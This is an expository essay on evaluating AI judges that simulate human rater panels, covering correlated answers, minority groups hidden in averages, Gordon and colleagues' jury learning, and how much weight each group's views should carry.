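A judge can match a panel's distribution on every question and still give combinations of answers that no panelist gave. Suppose half of the panel answers yes to two questions about a reply, and the other half answers no to both. A judge that draws each answer separately from the 50/50 split matches the panel on each question, but half the time it gives one yes and one no. Its total variation distance from the panel is 0 on each question and 0.5 over the four possible pairs of answers.

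This matters more as the number of items grows. Suppose 10% of people object to each of ten replies.

| | Object to none of the ten | Object to all ten | Average number of objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people object every time | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| A judge draws each verdict separately | 35% | almost nobody | 1 |

Nine users in ten have no complaint, and the tenth objects to everything the chatbot writes. Someone reading the judge's figures could wrongly conclude that most users will occasionally see something they dislike.

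Researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents face the same problem. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) includes a baseline that draws each answer independently from the human distribution for that question. Among the paper's baselines, it performs best on distribution alone and worst on correlations between questions.

Models can also exaggerate the correlations between answers to different questions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study in which simulated philosophers' answers were more strongly correlated than real philosophers' answers. It also cites evidence that neither describing a persona in the prompt nor fine-tuning reproduces the correlations in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey.

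*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) checks for both errors by calculating the correlation between every pair of questions, once for people and once for the model. Correlating the two sets shows whether the same questions go together, and the root-mean-square difference between them shows whether the links are equally strong. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) generates a person's answers to the whole questionnaire together, then adjusts how often it selects each completed questionnaire so that the share of each answer to a question also matches its predictions.

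An AI judge could predict all of a rater's verdicts together in the same way. The evaluator would need raters who had each judged many of the same items, which crowdsourced datasets often lack.

### Small groups in large averages

Average distances can also hide a judge's failure to represent a small group. Suppose a group that makes up 10% of the population is alone in objecting to a reply. A judge that reports no objections is only 0.10 away in total variation. On another reply, a judge that reports a true 55/45 split as 67/33 is 0.12 away, so it scores worse even though it reports both sides. If the group is alone in objecting to one reply in ten, ignoring its objections adds only 0.01 to the average distance over the test set. But when the judge is compared with that group alone, its distance on each of those replies is 1, the largest possible.

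Errors on different groups can also cancel out. In an example by Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose an option, but a model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Its predictions match the overall 50/50 split but are off by 60 percentage points for each group.

The evaluator therefore has to compare the judge with each group separately, as in the group-wise replacement test by Omar and colleagues, and report how many people are in each group. This works only for groups the dataset records. Grouping people by how they vote, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did, can reveal a minority that does not correspond to any demographic category.

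### How jury learning works

Jury learning, a system by Gordon and colleagues, lets developers choose whose votes count and keeps individual raters separate until the final step. The researchers trained it on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, and all the raters reported attributes such as their gender, race and politics.

The system first learns to predict how each person in the pool would rate a new comment. Like a film recommender, it combines the comment's content with the person's groups and earlier ratings. The developer then chooses the makeup of the jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries that fit this description, averages the jurors' predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of these averages as the verdict.

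The developer also sees how many of the 100 juries would have decided differently, and the smallest change to the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict. The make-up can depend on the comment. For example, a comment about women's rights can go to a jury with more women.

A group may need more than half the seats on a jury to block a reply that most of its members find unacceptable. In the safety filter example, 80% of a small group and 2% of everyone else find a reply unacceptable. If the group gets six of the twelve seats, an average of 41% of the jury votes against the reply. The group needs eight seats before we would expect a majority to reject it. A developer could advertise that the group holds half the seats and still pass nearly all such replies.

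The researchers asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original pool of raters. Their verdicts differed from a standard classifier's in 14% of cases, which tended to involve comments that had divided the raters more than usual. Some of these differences may have come from something other than the make-up of the juries, because the standard classifier was a separate model that made one prediction for everybody. Using the same system to compare each jury with one that mirrors the original pool would isolate the effect of the juries' make-up.

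### Descriptions or earlier ratings?

A judge can represent a person through a demographic description or the person's past ratings. Gordon and colleagues compared the two by leaving individual identities out of one version of their model.

| What the model uses besides the comment | Average error on one person's rating (scale 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.90 |
| The person's groups | 0.81 |
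| The person's groups and earlier ratings | 0.61 |

Groups alone account for less than a third of the improvement. The full model's error also varied less between groups. The standard classifier's average error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, while the full model's was 0.65 and 0.62.

Earlier ratings may help partly because they show how harshly someone uses the scale, not what the person values. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which adjusting only for each annotator's general level made predictions far more accurate. In the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, a person's average rating was nearly as good a predictor as Gemini. Data on a person also may not carry over to new topics. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes earlier work that predicted people's missing survey answers well but did less well on questions the survey had never asked.

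Even so, descriptions are the weaker basis. A description such as "a conservative woman over 60" doesn't include how one such woman differs from another, so a judge will tend to treat them all alike. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* lists several studies in which simulated samples varied too little and flattened or caricatured groups. Naming a group in the prompt also helped only a little in the image study by Rastogi and colleagues. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite a 2025 method that falls between the two approaches. It summarises a person's values in words and predicts ratings better than demographics do.

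Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking whether a description brings the judge closer to the group:

Δ = D(P₀, P_group) − D(P_described, P_group)

D is a distance, such as total variation. P₀ is the judge's prediction without the group's description, P_described is its prediction with the description, and P_group is the group's actual split. Suppose 60% of a group accept a reply, and adding the description raises the judge's prediction from 50% to 90%. The prediction moves in the right direction but too far, so the distance grows from 0.10 to 0.30 and Δ is −0.20. The test set should also include items on which groups agree, because a judge that predicts a difference on those items is stereotyping.

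### How much should each group count?

Even if the judge predicted everyone's opinion perfectly, someone would still have to decide how to combine the predictions. The table shows three ways to combine them for the reply that is unacceptable to 80% of one tenth of the population and to 2% of everyone else. The last column uses the safety filter's threshold of 16.7%.

| Whose views count | Weighted share who object | Decision |
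|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 9.8% | pass |
| The small group and everyone else, half each | 41% | block |
| Only the small group, as the people most affected | 80% | block |

Counting everyone equally is the only one of these options that estimates public opinion. The main objection is that a small group may lose every time. Defenders of equal counting can answer that the decision rule causes this, not the count. As with the safety filter, the developer can treat harm to that group as more serious without overstating the group's size.

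Giving groups equal weight makes sense when the aim is to present arguments, since an argument isn't weaker because few people make it. But Wu and Bodhwani note that the result depends on how the developer defines the groups. If "everyone else" counts as five groups instead of one, the weighted share of objectors falls from 41% to 15% and the reply passes. Defenders of equal weighting can answer that groups based on people's votes are less arbitrary than categories the developer picks. That helps, but an algorithm still has to set the boundaries between viewpoints.

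The case for giving priority to those most affected is that the target of an insult has more at stake than a bystander and may understand the insult better. Ten of the 16 moderators in the jury study favoured groups that the sample comments targeted. But it is hard to decide who counts as affected, because someone whose comment a platform removes is affected too. Supporters can fairly reply that some cases are still clear. They still need to explain how much extra weight is enough, since the table's last row leaves out 90% of the population.

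Sorensen and colleagues describe a formula that covers a range of positions between average benefit and protection of the worst-off. If u_i is the benefit to person i, the value of a reply is

w = ((1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0, this is the average benefit. As α grows, the people who benefit least count for more, until only the worst-off person matters. (At α = 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean.) Suppose a reply is worth 0.2 to ten people in 100 and 0.98 to the others. It scores 0.90 at α = 0, 0.71 at α = 2 and 0.35 at α = 5. A blander reply worth 0.6 to everyone would score lower than the first at α = 0 and α = 2, but higher at α = 5. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to choose α, and the formula works only if 0.6 represents the same benefit for each person.

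The right weighting depends on the use. An estimate of public opinion should count people equally. A tool that helps users think through a question can give each viewpoint equal space if it also states how common each one is. Otherwise, users may mistake equal space for equal support. Extra weight for the people affected is appropriate in decisions about harm, where the developer has to defend it openly.

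### Who chooses the panel?

All these weightings depend on who is on the panel. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited English-speaking Americans, so their results reflect an American range of views. Sorensen and colleagues suggest either a representative jury or one that deliberately amplifies the voices of certain groups, such as users who face more harassment.

Letting the developer choose the jurors is risky. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could leave out a relevant group, and that racist jurors would produce a racist classifier. The best defence of letting the developer choose is that somebody always does, often without noticing. The average panel in their toxicity dataset was 74% White, although nobody had picked that figure for the platforms that might use the data.

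A published choice of jury is at least easier to dispute. Gordon and colleagues propose that organisations publish the make-up of their juries and let outsiders try other combinations. They compare the resulting debates to a procedure in US courts that lets a party object that a juror was removed on improper grounds. But a judge rules on that objection, whereas a platform that hears challenges to its own jury can reject them.

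### Does a predicted vote give anyone a say?

The jurors in jury learning never see the comment they supposedly judge. They can't ask for context, change their minds after hearing another juror or refuse to take part. Gordon and colleagues say their system leaves out the deliberation of real juries, and they warn that platforms could use it to avoid blame for their decisions. Critics can therefore argue that predicting people's votes uses their opinions without giving them any power.

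The strongest reply is that no large platform could put every comment before a real jury, so the alternative is usually a classifier that predicts the same people's views less accurately and doesn't reveal whose views it follows. For Black raters in the toxicity data, the standard classifier's average error was more than 70% higher than jury learning's. Better predictions can bring decisions closer to what a neglected group wants, even if its members never vote.

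This is a good case for better predictions, but it only shows that people's opinions can have influence. To have a say, people must also be able to correct wrong predictions and change the rules that turn predictions into decisions. A platform could let raters check a sample of the votes it attributes to them. It could also send appeals to juries of real people and give users a vote on the jury's make-up.

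People also need a way to raise views the developer hasn't thought of. Wu and Bodhwani point out that respondents can't select an option nobody offers them, however diverse the panel. In the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, participants wrote the statements others voted on, so they could add a viewpoint the researchers had missed. A judge that predicts votes on a fixed list of verdicts can't add missing viewpoints.
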